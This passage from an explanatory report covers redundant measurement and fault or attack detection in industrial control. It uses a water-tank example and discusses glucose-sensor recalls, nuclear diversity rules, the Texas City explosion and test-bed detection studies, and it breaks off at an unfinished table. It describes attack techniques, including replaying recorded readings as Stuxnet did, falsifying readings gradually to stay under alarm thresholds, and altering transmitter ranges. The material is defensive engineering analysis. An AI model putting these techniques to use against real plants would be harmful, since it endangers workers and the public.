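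The meters would catch the blocked outlet just as well. The outflow reading drops to zero while the inflow stays at 0.05 cubic metres a second. Within a minute, the calculated level has risen by 30 cm, although the screen still shows 2.00 m.

Now suppose that nothing is wrong with the tank, but each meter has a constant error, or bias, of 1 per cent. In the worst case, the inlet meter reads high and the outlet meter reads low:

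(0.0505 − 0.0495) ÷ 10 = 0.0001 metres a second, or 36 cm an hour.

If the two biases are equal and in the same direction, they cancel. If they are unrelated and typically 1 per cent, each contributes 18 cm an hour, and together they typically give √(18² + 18²), or about 25 cm an hour. Over a minute, that is less than half a centimetre, negligible beside the 30 cm rise from a blockage. Over eight hours it is 2 m, enough for the calculation to show a full tank as half full, or the reverse.

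An engineer could keep the drift small by restarting the calculation from the controller's level reading every five minutes. This would still catch a sudden blockage, but not a slow one. If the outlet lost 1 per cent of its flow while the float was jammed, the water would rise 18 cm an hour and overflow after about 11 hours. In each five-minute interval, the calculated and displayed levels would diverge by 1.5 cm, which is less than the meters' typical drift of 2 cm.

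Even perfect flow meters could not reveal a constant error in the float. If the float always read 30 cm too low, its reading would still rise and fall exactly as the flows required. Flow meters measure only changes in level, so correcting the starting value requires a measurement of the level itself. By the sensor-counting test, removing the only level gauge makes it impossible to work out the state.

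The tank should therefore have a second level gauge before it has any flow meters. The meters are a good next purchase because the supervisor can use them to tell which gauge is right when the two differ. If one gauge stays at 2.0 m while the other rises, and the meters show water entering but none leaving, the supervisor should believe the rising gauge. The meters serve as the further channel described in the AP1000 document, but they measure flow, a different variable with a known relationship to level.

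### Glucose sensors and the finger-prick test

People with diabetes who use automated insulin delivery also supervise a controller. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose, and a program uses the readings to adjust how much insulin a pump delivers. The user sees the same readings on a phone or a handheld reader. If the readings are falsely low, the pump delivers too little insulin, and the user may eat to correct a shortage that does not exist. Both responses raise the glucose further. A falsely low glucose reading can therefore lead the user to take the wrong action, whereas the tank's stuck reading only gave the supervisor no reason to act.

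The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in December 2025 that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors had a fault of this kind and were giving readings below the true glucose level. Its first notice listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November 2025. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that the problem affected about 3 million sensors, and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States. The FDA's updated *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class in February 2026.

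These figures cover everyone who used the sensors, and the FDA does not separate the people whose pumps acted on the readings. The wrong decisions it describes, eating too much carbohydrate and skipping or delaying insulin, are made by the users themselves. The case is therefore better evidence of how a false reading misleads a person than of how automated pumps respond to one.

Users of automated insulin systems can check the glucose sensor independently with a finger-prick test, which measures glucose in a drop of blood with a separate meter. The FDA tells patients to base treatment decisions on a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings do not match their symptoms or expectations, which makes the meter the trusted sensor. A second wearable sensor could show that something was wrong, but the user would not know which reading to follow, and both too much and too little insulin are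 dangerous.

Glucose is also the right quantity to check because it is the outcome. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps for a different fault. The pumps could falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. A finger-prick test can reveal the rising glucose whether the sensor has given the pump a false reading or the pump has stopped delivering insulin.

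However, a blood test can help only if the user takes one. Abbott's sensors are meant to replace routine blood tests for most treatment decisions, so many users will use the meter only when they already suspect a problem. A reading that is too low but believable may never make them suspicious. Testing at fixed times avoids this problem if the tests are frequent enough to catch a dangerous rise in glucose before it does harm.

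## Keeping the second measurement independent of the controller

A finger-prick meter shares almost nothing with the glucose sensor it checks, since it has its own battery, program and blood sample. Two level gauges on one tank usually share far more, because plants tend to buy them from the same maker, install them side by side and have the same technician maintain both. Anything the two gauges share can lead to what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or falsifies several channels at once.

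### What two gauges can share

The table lists seven things the tank's second gauge might share with the controller's gauge. The tapping point is where an instrument connects to the process.

| Shared between the gauges | How one cause misleads both | What separation costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping point | Sludge plugs the pipe that joins both gauges to the tank, and they go on measuring the water trapped in it | A second opening in the tank wall |
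| Measuring principle | A change in the liquid shifts both readings the same way | A different type of gauge, with its own spares and training |
| Power | A faulty supply upsets both | A separate circuit or a battery |
| Network | A failed switch leaves old values on both displays, or an intruder alters both | A dedicated cable and a meter on the panel |
| Software | The same error in the same program mishandles both signals | A device from another maker, or one with no software |
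| Calibration | A technician adjusts both gauges to the same wrong reference | A second reference and some extra time |
| Maintenance crew | One person makes the same mistake twice | A second person, or a different day |

Calibrating and maintaining the second sensor separately takes little more than a change to the work schedule. A new opening in the tank wall may have to wait until the tank is empty, so it is best to ask for one before construction.

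A less obvious drawback of using two measuring principles is that the gauges differ slightly even when both are working properly, and the supervisor has to tolerate that difference. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank calculates the depth from the weight of the water above it, while a radar gauge at the top measures the distance down to the surface. Foam can distort the radar reading but hardly affects the pressure. Warm water is lighter than cold, so a pressure sensor calibrated at 20°C would read about 5 cm low in 2 m of water at 80°C, while the radar would still be right.

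If both gauges share a power supply, a weak supply that makes them both read low is a bigger problem than a failure that blanks both displays, because the supervisor will notice blank displays.

Shared software is harder to judge. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for the staff who review digital systems in US nuclear plants, warns that duplicate systems may fail together if they have identical designs or run identical copies of a program. Using separate computers does not prevent this, because two copies of a program that receive the same input will make the same error. The guidance adds that only a few simple digital systems can be fully tested. It also warns that systems may be connected in ways their designers have not identified, which is a reason to trace the second gauge's path as carefully as the first.

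A one-way data link solves only part of the network problem. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, asked why a link that carries data only out of a safety system should need any analysis, since nothing can come back along it. The NRC's staff replied that shared information can cause failures. On the tank, a one-way link from the first gauge to a second display would also carry the gauge's false readings.

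### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose each of the tank's two gauges is out of order 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are out of order at any given moment is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

That is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that takes out both gauges. Each gauge then spends 0.1 per cent of the time failed for a shared reason and 0.9 per cent failed for a reason of its own, so the chance that both are out of order is:

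0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11 per cent.

This comes to nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as before, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it. A plant that already has two gauges gains more by separating them than by adding a third. A third gauge exposed to the same shared causes would reduce the figure only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent, while halving the shared fraction would reduce it to 0.059 per cent.

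Shared failures are also harder to notice, because they tend to make both gauges wrong in the same direction at the same time, whereas gauges that fail for separate reasons will often disagree. In the tank, even separate failures can go unnoticed, because the controller keeps the water near 2.0 m. If one gauge jammed in March and the other in June, both would stick near 2.0 m and agree.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a scoring method that gives sensors a beta factor of 1 to 10 per cent, depending on how well the designers have separated them. These values come largely from engineering judgement.

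Data on digital equipment are too thin to do much better. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites an earlier review of reports that US plants filed on events between 2005 and 2015. The review found 97 relevant digital events, of which 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. That 19 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the shared fraction, because plants file these reports only for events that matter to safety, so many faults confined to one channel never appear in them, and because some of the 18 were only potential common-cause failures.

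Liu and colleagues found 43 digital events in the same kind of report for 2016 to 2023, 20 of them related to software. A broader industry database held 636 for 1997 to 2023. The cause was unknown for 61 per cent of the software-related failures and 88 per cent of the hardware-related ones. The databases also did not consistently record how many devices were in service or for how long, and both figures are needed to calculate a failure rate.

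### The nuclear requirement for separate displays and controls

The NRC deals with this uncertainty by requiring a fallback that works differently. Its guidance for reviewers rests on a four-point policy that the agency's commissioners approved in May 2023. The fourth point requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of a new digital system and diverse from it, meaning that the same common-cause failure is unlikely to affect them.

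Operators must be able to start a nuclear plant's critical safety functions by hand and monitor the measurements that support them. For reactors now running in the United States, the NRC gives five examples of these functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the system, isolating the containment building and keeping it intact. The plant must identify the smallest set of displays and controls needed for this. It must also show that people can carry out the actions reliably, and support them with written procedures and training.

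The policy does not require the separate displays to be hardwired (connected by dedicated circuits that do not pass through shared software or a shared network). They also need not meet the standard for safety equipment, as long as their quality is good enough for the task. A second digital system can therefore qualify if the same defect is unlikely to affect both systems. An applicant may also propose a different arrangement that is equally safe.

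The rest of the policy is more flexible than the 1993 version, which required a plant to have a diverse means of performing any safety function that a common-cause failure could disable, or of performing a different function in its place. The 2023 version also accepts other ways of preventing or limiting the failure, or an analysis showing that the failure adds very little risk. One way to show this is to assume that the failure is certain and calculate how much the estimated chance of core damage rises. The increase counts as not significant if it is less than one in a million per year and the chance of a large early release of radioactive material rises by less than one in ten million per year.

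### The dispute over diversity

In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asks the agency to withdraw the policy and to stop assuming, when it reviews a plant's defences, that a digital system contains a common-cause failure. The analogue equipment now in service is wearing out and increasingly fails at random, while digital replacements can diagnose many of their own faults. Because of the assumption, plants must seek licence amendments for some replacements, which the institute calls costly and inefficient. The institute also points out that regulators already consider digital common-cause failures too unlikely to include among the events a plant is ordinarily designed for, and it wants them judged by their likelihood, like other rare events.

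Some owners have put off digital upgrades and kept repairing old equipment, and a rule that keeps worn-out equipment in service can reduce safety. A diverse backup also adds parts to test, requires more training, and introduces another system that could act when it should not.

The NRC staff had already answered several of these points while preparing the 2024 guidance. When NEI asked to use best-estimate probabilities for common-cause failures, the staff replied that current data and experience could not support them, although reviewers may accept a conservative probability below 1 if the applicant justifies it. NEI also objected to a requirement that an applicant's hazard analysis be "correct and complete". The staff answered that diversity is necessary because nobody can be sure a design is free of common-cause failures, so an applicant who wants less diversity must justify greater confidence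 in the design.

The records that Liu and colleagues examined support the staff on the narrow question of data, but they do not show that common-cause failures are frequent. The institute could fairly argue that a lack of data should not count against digital equipment forever.

The two sides agreed on one alternative to diversity. A watchdog is a device that waits for a regular signal from a program and acts if the signal stops. NEI suggested that a watchdog independent of the main software could move the actuators to a safe position, and the staff revised the guidance to include an example of an alternative approach. On the tank, a watchdog could close the inlet if the program froze. It would not respond to a jammed float, because the program would still be running and sending its signal on time. Measures like this can replace some diverse equipment for operating valves and pumps, but they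 don't give the supervisor a second reading of the level. The industry's case against separate displays is therefore weaker than its case against separate automatic equipment.

The NRC has since moved closer to the industry on procedure. According to its *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026), the NRC discussed NEI's recommendations in January 2026 and planned a workshop on common-cause failure for February. By April, NRC staff were due to discuss completing their work on the recommendations and to outline further reform. However, NEI had also asked the NRC to drop the rule that makes IEEE standards on safety systems binding, and the NRC (2025) instead proposed updating the rule to adopt the 2018 edition of one such standard.

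On 20 November 2026, the agency published draft changes to another guidance document, on digital upgrades that plants can make without prior approval. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to exclude the systems that shut down the reactor and start its emergency equipment. Comments are due within 30 days of publication, so the change is not yet final.

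The requirement for separate displays appears to be unchanged, but NRC staff apply it when they review an application. If more plants upgrade these systems without applying, the staff will have fewer chances to check the displays before operators depend on them.

### Separation in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants commonly follow IEC 61511, an international standard for protection systems. A protection system is separate equipment that shuts a process down or makes it safe when the process passes a limit. Unless a company builds its ordinary control system to the same standard, it must keep the control and protection systems separate enough that a control fault cannot undermine the protection. One device should not serve both systems if its failure would upset the process and disable the protection against that upset. For example, if the tank's float jammed low, it would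 make the controller open the inlet and would also disable any protection that relied on the float. The standard allows a shared device of this kind if an analysis finds the overall risk acceptable.

IEC 61511 focuses more on the automatic shutdown than on what the supervisor can see. A plant may show the protection system's readings on the ordinary control screens, as long as the designers allow for the ways those screens can fail. The standard has no requirement as direct as the NRC's for independent displays in the control room.

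A plant that follows the standard can still give its supervisor an independent reading cheaply. Suppose the tank has a protection system that uses its own level sensor and closes the inlet at 3.5 m. A separate meter wired to that sensor would give the supervisor a second reading for little more than the price of the meter and a cable. The circuit needs an isolator, so that a fault in the meter cannot disturb the shutdown. If the sensor fails, however, the supervisor loses both the second reading and the automatic shutdown.

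### Texas City: separate instruments that had stopped working

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had been restarting a unit with a 170-foot (52 m) distillation tower. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the tower without letting any out. It overflowed into the pipework at the top and then into a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board published its report on the accident in 2007.

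A level transmitter on the tower fed the control room screen and a first high-level alarm. A separate, hardwired switch operated a second high-level alarm. Workers could also see the level directly through a sight glass, a window in a pipe on the side of the tower.

The crew could not tell from any of the level instruments that the tower was filling up. The transmitter covered only about the bottom 9 feet. It worked by weighing a partly submerged float, and its calibration was wrong for the liquid in the tower. Once the liquid covered the float, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the liquid warmed. The screen therefore showed a slowly falling level while the tower filled. Shortly after 1 p.m., it showed 7.9 feet, but the Board calculated that the real level was 158 feet. The sight glass was too dirty to read. The first alarm had sounded during the night, when the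 level passed its setting, but the second never sounded.

In theory, these instruments were reasonably independent. A switch, a window and a transmitter work on different principles, and only the transmitter depended on that calibration. If each had been out of order 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would have been out together for about 30 seconds a year. But all three depended on the plant's maintenance. Managers allowed the startup although workers had already reported problems with the transmitter and the sight glass. Technicians also did not finish the instrument and alarm checks that the startup procedure required.

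A working second alarm might not have prevented the accident. The crew had acknowledged the first alarm and kept filling, and crews had often filled the tower above the specified level in earlier startups. A readable sight glass or a transmitter with a longer scale would probably have helped more, because either could have shown the crew that the falling figure on the screen was wrong.

### Proof testing

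The switch at Texas City had a fault that normal operation does not reveal. A high-level alarm is silent when the level is safe and also when the alarm is broken. The tank's second gauge has the same problem, since it reads about 2.0 m on a normal day whether it works or not. A proof test finds such faults by deliberately trying to make the instrument respond. IEC 61511 requires these tests for protection systems, from the sensor to the equipment that takes the protective action.

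The time between tests largely determines how long a hidden fault lasts. If a gauge jams at random about once in 50 years and a technician tests it once a year, it has a 2 per cent chance of jamming between two tests. On average the fault begins halfway through the year, so the gauge is out of order for:

0.02 × ½ = 0.01, or 1 per cent of the time.

This is the figure used in the common-cause calculation. Testing only every five years would raise it to about 5 per cent, and testing every six months would lower it to 0.5 per cent. With six-monthly tests and a tenth of failures still shared, both gauges would be out of order about 0.05 per cent of the time instead of 0.11 per cent. More frequent tests shorten shared failures as well as separate ones, because a fault that jams both gauges also stays hidden until somebody checks.

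The test has to cover the whole path from the water to the dial. A technician who feeds an electrical signal into the tank's second gauge learns whether the cable and dial work, but learns nothing about the float. Lifting the float by hand tests more, but if the float sits in a side chamber, this would miss a blocked pipe between the chamber and the tank. The most complete test is to raise the water level in the tank and compare the gauge with a dipstick.

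Testing can also cause the failures it is meant to find. A technician may close the valve between a gauge and the tank and forget to reopen it, and one who tests both gauges on the same morning may leave both valves closed. Testing the gauges six months apart, with different people if possible, makes this less likely. Hidden faults are also most likely at the end of a long interval without a test, and staggering the tests keeps both gauges from reaching that point at the same time.

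### Sensors outside the control network

Deliberate falsification is harder to defend against than ordinary faults because an intruder can look for whatever the two channels share. Engineers who follow cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory developed and the US Department of Energy adopted as a national strategy in 2022, try to limit the physical damage an intruder could do after getting into the control network. For example, they might wire a few important sensors to displays outside that network.

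Keeping the second measurement independent can be simple. Level transmitters commonly send their readings as an electric current, from 4 milliamps for an empty tank to 20 for a full one. With 2.0 m of water in the 4 m tank, the current is 12 milliamps. A plain meter in the same circuit can display the level with no program or network between it and the transmitter. An intruder who replayed old readings on the control screen, as Stuxnet did, could not change what the meter displayed.

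However, the meter and the screen would still share the transmitter. Many transmitters accept digital commands over the same two wires that carry the current. An intruder who can send these commands could change the transmitter's range from 4 m to 8 m. A full tank would then produce 12 milliamps, and both displays would show 2.0 m. Some transmitters have a physical switch that blocks changes to their settings. A second sensor on its own cable gives stronger protection if nobody can reach its settings through the network.

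If a sensor is kept off the network, engineers cannot adjust it remotely, and the plant's computers cannot record its readings or compare them with the controller's. A device that physically allows data to travel only from the sensor to the network lets the computers record and compare the readings without giving an intruder a way back to the sensor. The NRC guidance accepts such devices for keeping outsiders away from nuclear safety systems. The supervisor still needs the directly wired meter, because an intruder could falsify the copied readings once they reached the network.

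## Comparing the two measurements and setting an alarm

A second level gauge helps only if somebody notices when it disagrees with the screen. A supervisor who looked at both every ten minutes could miss the whole 400 seconds between the outlet blocking and the tank overflowing. A small device can compare the two readings every second and sound an alarm when they differ by too much. It should be separate from the controller, because a check inside the control program stops when the program freezes.

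The designer has to decide how large a difference should set off the alarm. A low limit causes false alarms, and a high one delays real alarms.

### The residual and its noise

A residual is the difference between two values that should agree, such as two readings or a reading and a prediction. For the tank, it is the second gauge's reading minus the reading on the screen.

Two working gauges rarely agree exactly, because ripples and electrical interference add random errors. Suppose each gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm, so that about two-thirds of its readings fall within 2 cm of the true level. If the errors are independent, they sometimes cancel, and the standard deviation of the residual is less than 4 cm:

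√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 cm.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule sounds the alarm whenever the residual passes a fixed threshold in either direction. Three standard deviations, or 8.5 cm, may look like a cautious choice. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the residual passes that threshold by chance in only 0.27 per cent of checks. But a device that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day:

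0.0027 × 86,400 ≈ 233 false alarms a day.

With a threshold of five standard deviations, or 14.1 cm, the chance falls to about 6 in 10 million per check, or one false alarm about every 20 days. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), recommend stating the expected time between false alarms, because a rate of 0.1 per cent per check sounds low but can produce frequent false alarms if the system checks often.

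The stricter alarm takes longer to respond. When the outlet blocks and the screen sticks at 2.00 m, the second gauge's reading rises by half a centimetre a second. The residual reaches 8.5 cm after about 17 seconds and 14.1 cm after about 28, give or take a few seconds for noise. The extra 11 seconds is a small delay out of 400, and worth accepting to eliminate nearly all the false alarms.

Even one false alarm every 20 days is frequent compared with real faults. If each gauge jams about once in 50 years, as in the earlier proof-testing example, one of the two jams every 25 years. The supervisor would hear about 450 false alarms for every real jam. A threshold of six standard deviations would, in theory, reduce this to one false alarm in 16 years and still detect the blockage in 34 seconds. But real errors seldom follow the bell-shaped curve that far from the mean. An air bubble or an electrical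 spike can produce a difference that would be almost impossible under the formula, so engineers should also count the false alarms on the running plant.

The calculation also assumes that the residual averages zero. The pressure sensor in the previous section, which reads 5 cm low in hot water, breaks that assumption. With a constant difference of 5 cm, the 8.5 cm alarm would sound on about one check in nine, and the 14.1 cm alarm would sound 53 times a day instead of once every 20 days. The designer should measure the average residual at the tank's working temperature and subtract it before choosing a threshold.

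### Persistence and cumulative sums

A persistence rule requires several large residuals in a row before the alarm sounds, because a random error usually passes quickly while a stuck reading stays wrong. For example, the alarm might sound when the residual exceeds 7 cm in the same direction on three successive checks. Noise in the gauges would cause a false alarm about once in 20 days, and the rule would detect the blocked outlet after about 16 seconds.

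A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, also takes account of differences too small to pass a threshold. For the tank, it could work like this:

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. Every second, add the residual and subtract an allowance of 1.5 cm.
3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum passes 35 cm, sound the alarm and start again from zero.

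A parallel sum does the same with the sign of the residual reversed, to catch a screen that reads too high. While both gauges work, subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sums back towards zero. After the outlet blocks, the residual grows by 0.5 cm every second. At ten seconds it is 5 cm, which adds 3.5 cm and brings the sum to 14 cm. At 15 seconds the sum reaches 39 cm and the alarm sounds.

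The table compares the rules on the blocked outlet and on a smaller fault, a screen that suddenly starts reading 4 cm too low and stays that way. All the figures assume independent errors.

| Rule | False alarms | Time to detect blocked outlet | Average time to detect a steady 4 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual over 8.5 cm | 233 a day | 17 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Residual over 14.1 cm | One in 20 days | 28 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
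| Residual over 7 cm, three times running | One in 20 days | 16 seconds | 6½ minutes |
| Cumulative sum | One in 18 days | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

Any of these rules would catch the blocked outlet with most of the 400 seconds left. The cumulative sum is much better at finding small, lasting errors, such as a mistake in calibration, but it is also the most prone to false alarms from a harmless offset. If nobody corrected for the 5 cm effect of hot water, its alarm would sound about every ten seconds.

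Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to choose the allowance and the threshold. Their version squares each residual and divides the result by the residual's variance, which gives a number that averages 1 for a single working sensor. The allowance must be larger than that average, or the sum will climb until it sets off the alarm, however high the threshold. A smaller allowance makes the test more sensitive to both faults and errors in the designer's estimate of the noise. Once the allowance is fixed, the designer raises the threshold until the average number of checks between false alarms is acceptable.

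Settings that give few false alarms in one use can give too many in another. A common choice for factory quality charts is an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations. With these settings, false alarms come 465 samples apart on average, according to SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a help page for statistical software. That is 19 days for an inspector who measures one part an hour, but it would be less than eight minutes on the tank.

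Persistence rules and cumulative sums both depend heavily on errors being independent from one second to the next. In a real tank, a slow wave can push a reading the same way for several seconds. Noise alone puts the residual beyond 7 cm for about 1,150 seconds a day. If waves grouped those seconds into stretches of ten, the three-in-a-row rule would trigger the alarm about 115 times a day. The designer can avoid these false alarms by waiting longer than a typical wave lasts before sounding the alarm, or by comparing readings less often.

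### Which gauge is wrong

A residual of 30 cm shows that something is wrong, but not whether the screen is 30 cm too low or the second gauge is 30 cm too high. A better threshold or a longer wait can't settle this, because the device has only the difference between the two readings.

With a third gauge, designers often have the system use the middle reading, so that one wild value has little effect. But if two of the gauges share a plugged pipe, the middle reading will come from one of those two and will be wrong.

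The tank's two flow meters can take the place of the third gauge, as described earlier. They help less with a disagreement that began before anyone was watching, because they measure only changes in level.

A working gauge with 2 cm of noise would almost never show the same value to the centimetre for a minute, so a constant reading suggests a fault. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017), in *NoiSense*, trained a program to recognise individual sensors by their noise. It identified them with 90 to 97 per cent accuracy in experiments on 44 level, flow and other sensors. They point out that a sensor with a blocked or cut signal gives a constant reading without its usual noise. On the tank, a check for missing noise could reveal the stuck reading before the outlet blocked, while the level was still correct. The check would need the raw signal, since many displays smooth and round their readings, and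 it would not detect a jammed float if electrical noise in the cable continued.

### Slow drift

If one gauge drifts by a centimetre a day, the residual between the two grows at the same rate and eventually sets off the alarm. But a program that resets the average residual to zero every night, to correct for changes in temperature, would also cancel each day's drift. After a month, the reading on the screen would be 30 cm wrong, and no alarm would have sounded. The program therefore needs a limit on its total correction since the last calibration.

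Comparing a reading with a prediction creates the same problem when each prediction starts from the previous reading. Suppose a program uses the flow meters to predict the tank's level one second ahead, starting from the level on the screen. With the outlet blocked, it predicts 2.005 m and the screen shows 2.00 m. This half-centimetre difference is well within the noise. The program then starts again from 2.00 m, so the difference never grows, and the tank overflows while every residual stays below the threshold. A longer prediction would reveal the blockage, but over hours the meters' own errors would build up, as the earlier calculation showed.

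Someone who falsifies readings can exploit this gap by keeping each false reading close to the prediction. Urbina and colleagues measured how much harm such readings could do on a room-sized water treatment test bed. The controller closed a tank's inlet when the level reading reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so a reading 0.3 m too low was enough to cause an overflow. The researchers tried 20 sets of false readings, which lasted 40 minutes on average and stayed below the alarm threshold.

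With a fixed threshold, the false readings could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A cumulative sum kept the error below 0.3 m with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. The researchers called that tolerable, but it comes to eight or nine a day for a single tank. They estimated the rate from about three false alarms in eight hours of normal running.

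The same team also tested a pump that kept running while its status signal read "off". They set a fixed threshold and a cumulative sum to a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent each, and only the cumulative sum detected the fault. These results favour tests that accumulate deviations over time, though they come from a plant whose water level follows a simple and well-known equation. For the acidity of the water, which is harder to predict, better models of the process also reduced the harm that undetected false readings could do.

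### Stuxnet and replayed readings

According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), Stuxnet recorded the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack, then replayed the recording to the control room in a loop while the attack went on. The alarm software received the same recording, so its input gave no more sign of the attack than the operators' readings did.

A plausibility check tests whether a reading is within its range, changes at a believable speed and fits the other readings. Replayed readings pass because they were recorded while the plant was working normally. They also contain the right noise, so checking for a missing noise pattern does not detect them. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares replaying readings to intruders replaying old footage on a security camera.

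A residual calculated from a model of the process often fails too. According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), a small mismatch between the recording and the model's predictions keeps growing in an unstable system until the ordinary test detects it, but dies away in a stable system, which makes the test useless. Engineers design control systems to be stable, so this failure is likely to be common.

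A separately wired gauge exposes a replay because the difference between the two measurements grows, as it does with a stuck reading. The device that compares them also has to be out of the intruder's reach.

Where there is no such gauge, the plant can test whether its readings respond to its commands. The control researchers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random variation to the commands and keeping it secret. Engineers call this variation a watermark. A program that knows the watermark calculates:

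residual = new reading − (old reading + expected effect of the normal command + expected effect of the watermark).

True readings contain the watermark's effect, so it cancels out of the residual. Replayed readings were recorded earlier and do not contain it, so the subtraction leaves the effect in the residual with its sign reversed. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains, the program can detect the replay by checking whether the residual correlates with the watermark.

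On the tank, the watermark could raise or lower the inflow by a tenth, with the direction chosen at random each minute. That changes the flow by 0.005 cubic metres a second, and the level over one minute by:

0.005 × 60 ÷ 10 = 0.03 m, or 3 cm,

after allowing for the controller's own corrections. If the program averages ten readings around the start of each minute and ten around the end, noise would make a true reading appear to move the wrong way only about once a day. A replayed reading has an even chance of moving the wrong way each minute. An alarm at the first mismatch would therefore catch the replay within six minutes in 63 cases out of 64. The tank overflows in a little under seven, so even this fairly large variation would leave the supervisor very little time in some cases.

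A larger watermark speeds up detection but worsens control. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) choose the watermark that gives the best chance of detection for a given loss of control performance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) sets up the same choice as an optimisation problem. On the tank, the level would wander by several centimetres, and the inlet valve would wear faster because the watermark alone would move it at least once every few minutes.

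The watermark must also be kept secret from the intruder. If the control program generates it, an intruder who has taken over that program can read it and add its expected effect to the false readings. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the random signal, so that an intruder who controls a sensor does not know what it should report. This requires that the intruder control neither the actuator nor the program that checks the response.

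Changes to the inflow need not be secret when testing for an ordinary fault, because a jammed float will not respond to them either way. Moving the valve slightly once an hour and checking that the reading follows could expose a stuck gauge days before the outlet blocked. If the reading does not follow, however, the supervisor still does not know the true level, just as when two gauges disagree.

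### Results from water-treatment test beds

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the water treatment test bed in Singapore that Adepu and Mathur used for their hackfests. Independent teams attacked the plant while programs checked that its readings obeyed physical rules, such as that a tank's level must change in line with its inflow and outflow. In 2016, checks inside the controllers detected 10 of 18 attacks. Six of the eight missed attacks had not disturbed the water treatment during the test, so they had no physical effect on the process for the checks to detect.

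Where a check runs can matter as much as its formula. In 2017, the checks inside the controllers detected 21 of 31 attacks. The same checks detected 24 when they ran on data from the plant's historian, the database that stores its readings. The three extra attacks were on the historian's data, which the controllers never received.

Neither version detected the failure when a sensor lost its connection to its controller for a few seconds. The controllers kept the last values they had received, and the checks used those values too. Adepu and Mathur thought that longer interruptions would probably have set off an alarm. The failure still resembles the tank's stuck reading on a smaller scale, and it shows the weakness of checking the controller's own copy of the data.

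Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018), in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a more elaborate check on data from the same plant. Their system, Scadman, runs copies of all six controllers' programs together with a simple model of the water. It compares the results with the readings and commands the real controllers report. It detected all 36 attacks in a dataset that other researchers also use, as well as attacks that replayed old readings to the operators' screens.

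At first, Scadman gave false alarms at a rate of 0.36 per cent. The normal data contained 496,800 points over seven days, so if each point counts as one check, that is about 1,800 false alarms, or some 250 a day, close to the tank's 233. Many arose when a level was near the point at which a controller switches a pump or valve, because the copy switched slightly earlier or later than the real controller. The researchers had the copy also try slightly higher and lower readings, and accept any command that one of them would have produced. With a level threshold of 5 mm, the false alarms disappeared.

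A week without false alarms is a good result, but it cannot show that the system would go months without one. A system that averaged two or three false alarms a week could have none in a given week by chance. The researchers also compared different thresholds on this data, and a plant with other equipment would have to find its own threshold.

Scadman has the same problem as the pair of gauges, since it can show that the controllers' reports conflict but not which controller is wrong. It also needs at least one controller that reports accurately and whose readings depend on what the falsely reporting controllers do. And because it starts each prediction from the last readings it accepted, readings that are falsified gradually can stay within its error margins. Adepu and colleagues respond that the safety limits in the controllers' own programs would stop the plant from going far wrong, but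 this is true only if the program enforcing the limit receives the true reading.

Newer work compares what the controllers exchange with what the supervisor's system records. In the Singapore plant, more than 95 per cent of the messages that carry process readings travel between controllers and never reach the supervisory records. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that infers from network traffic which bytes in each message hold which reading. It recovered 12 of the 13 readings and equipment states that two experts had identified in the traffic between controllers.

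Sheng and Zhao then gave these recovered values to two existing detection programs. In one test, a controller received a false level reading while the supervisory records kept showing a normal one. The table shows the results. The F1 score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Data available to the detector | PASAD: F1 score | PASAD: time to first alarm | GeCo: F1 score | GeCo: time to first alarm |
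|---|---|---|---|---|
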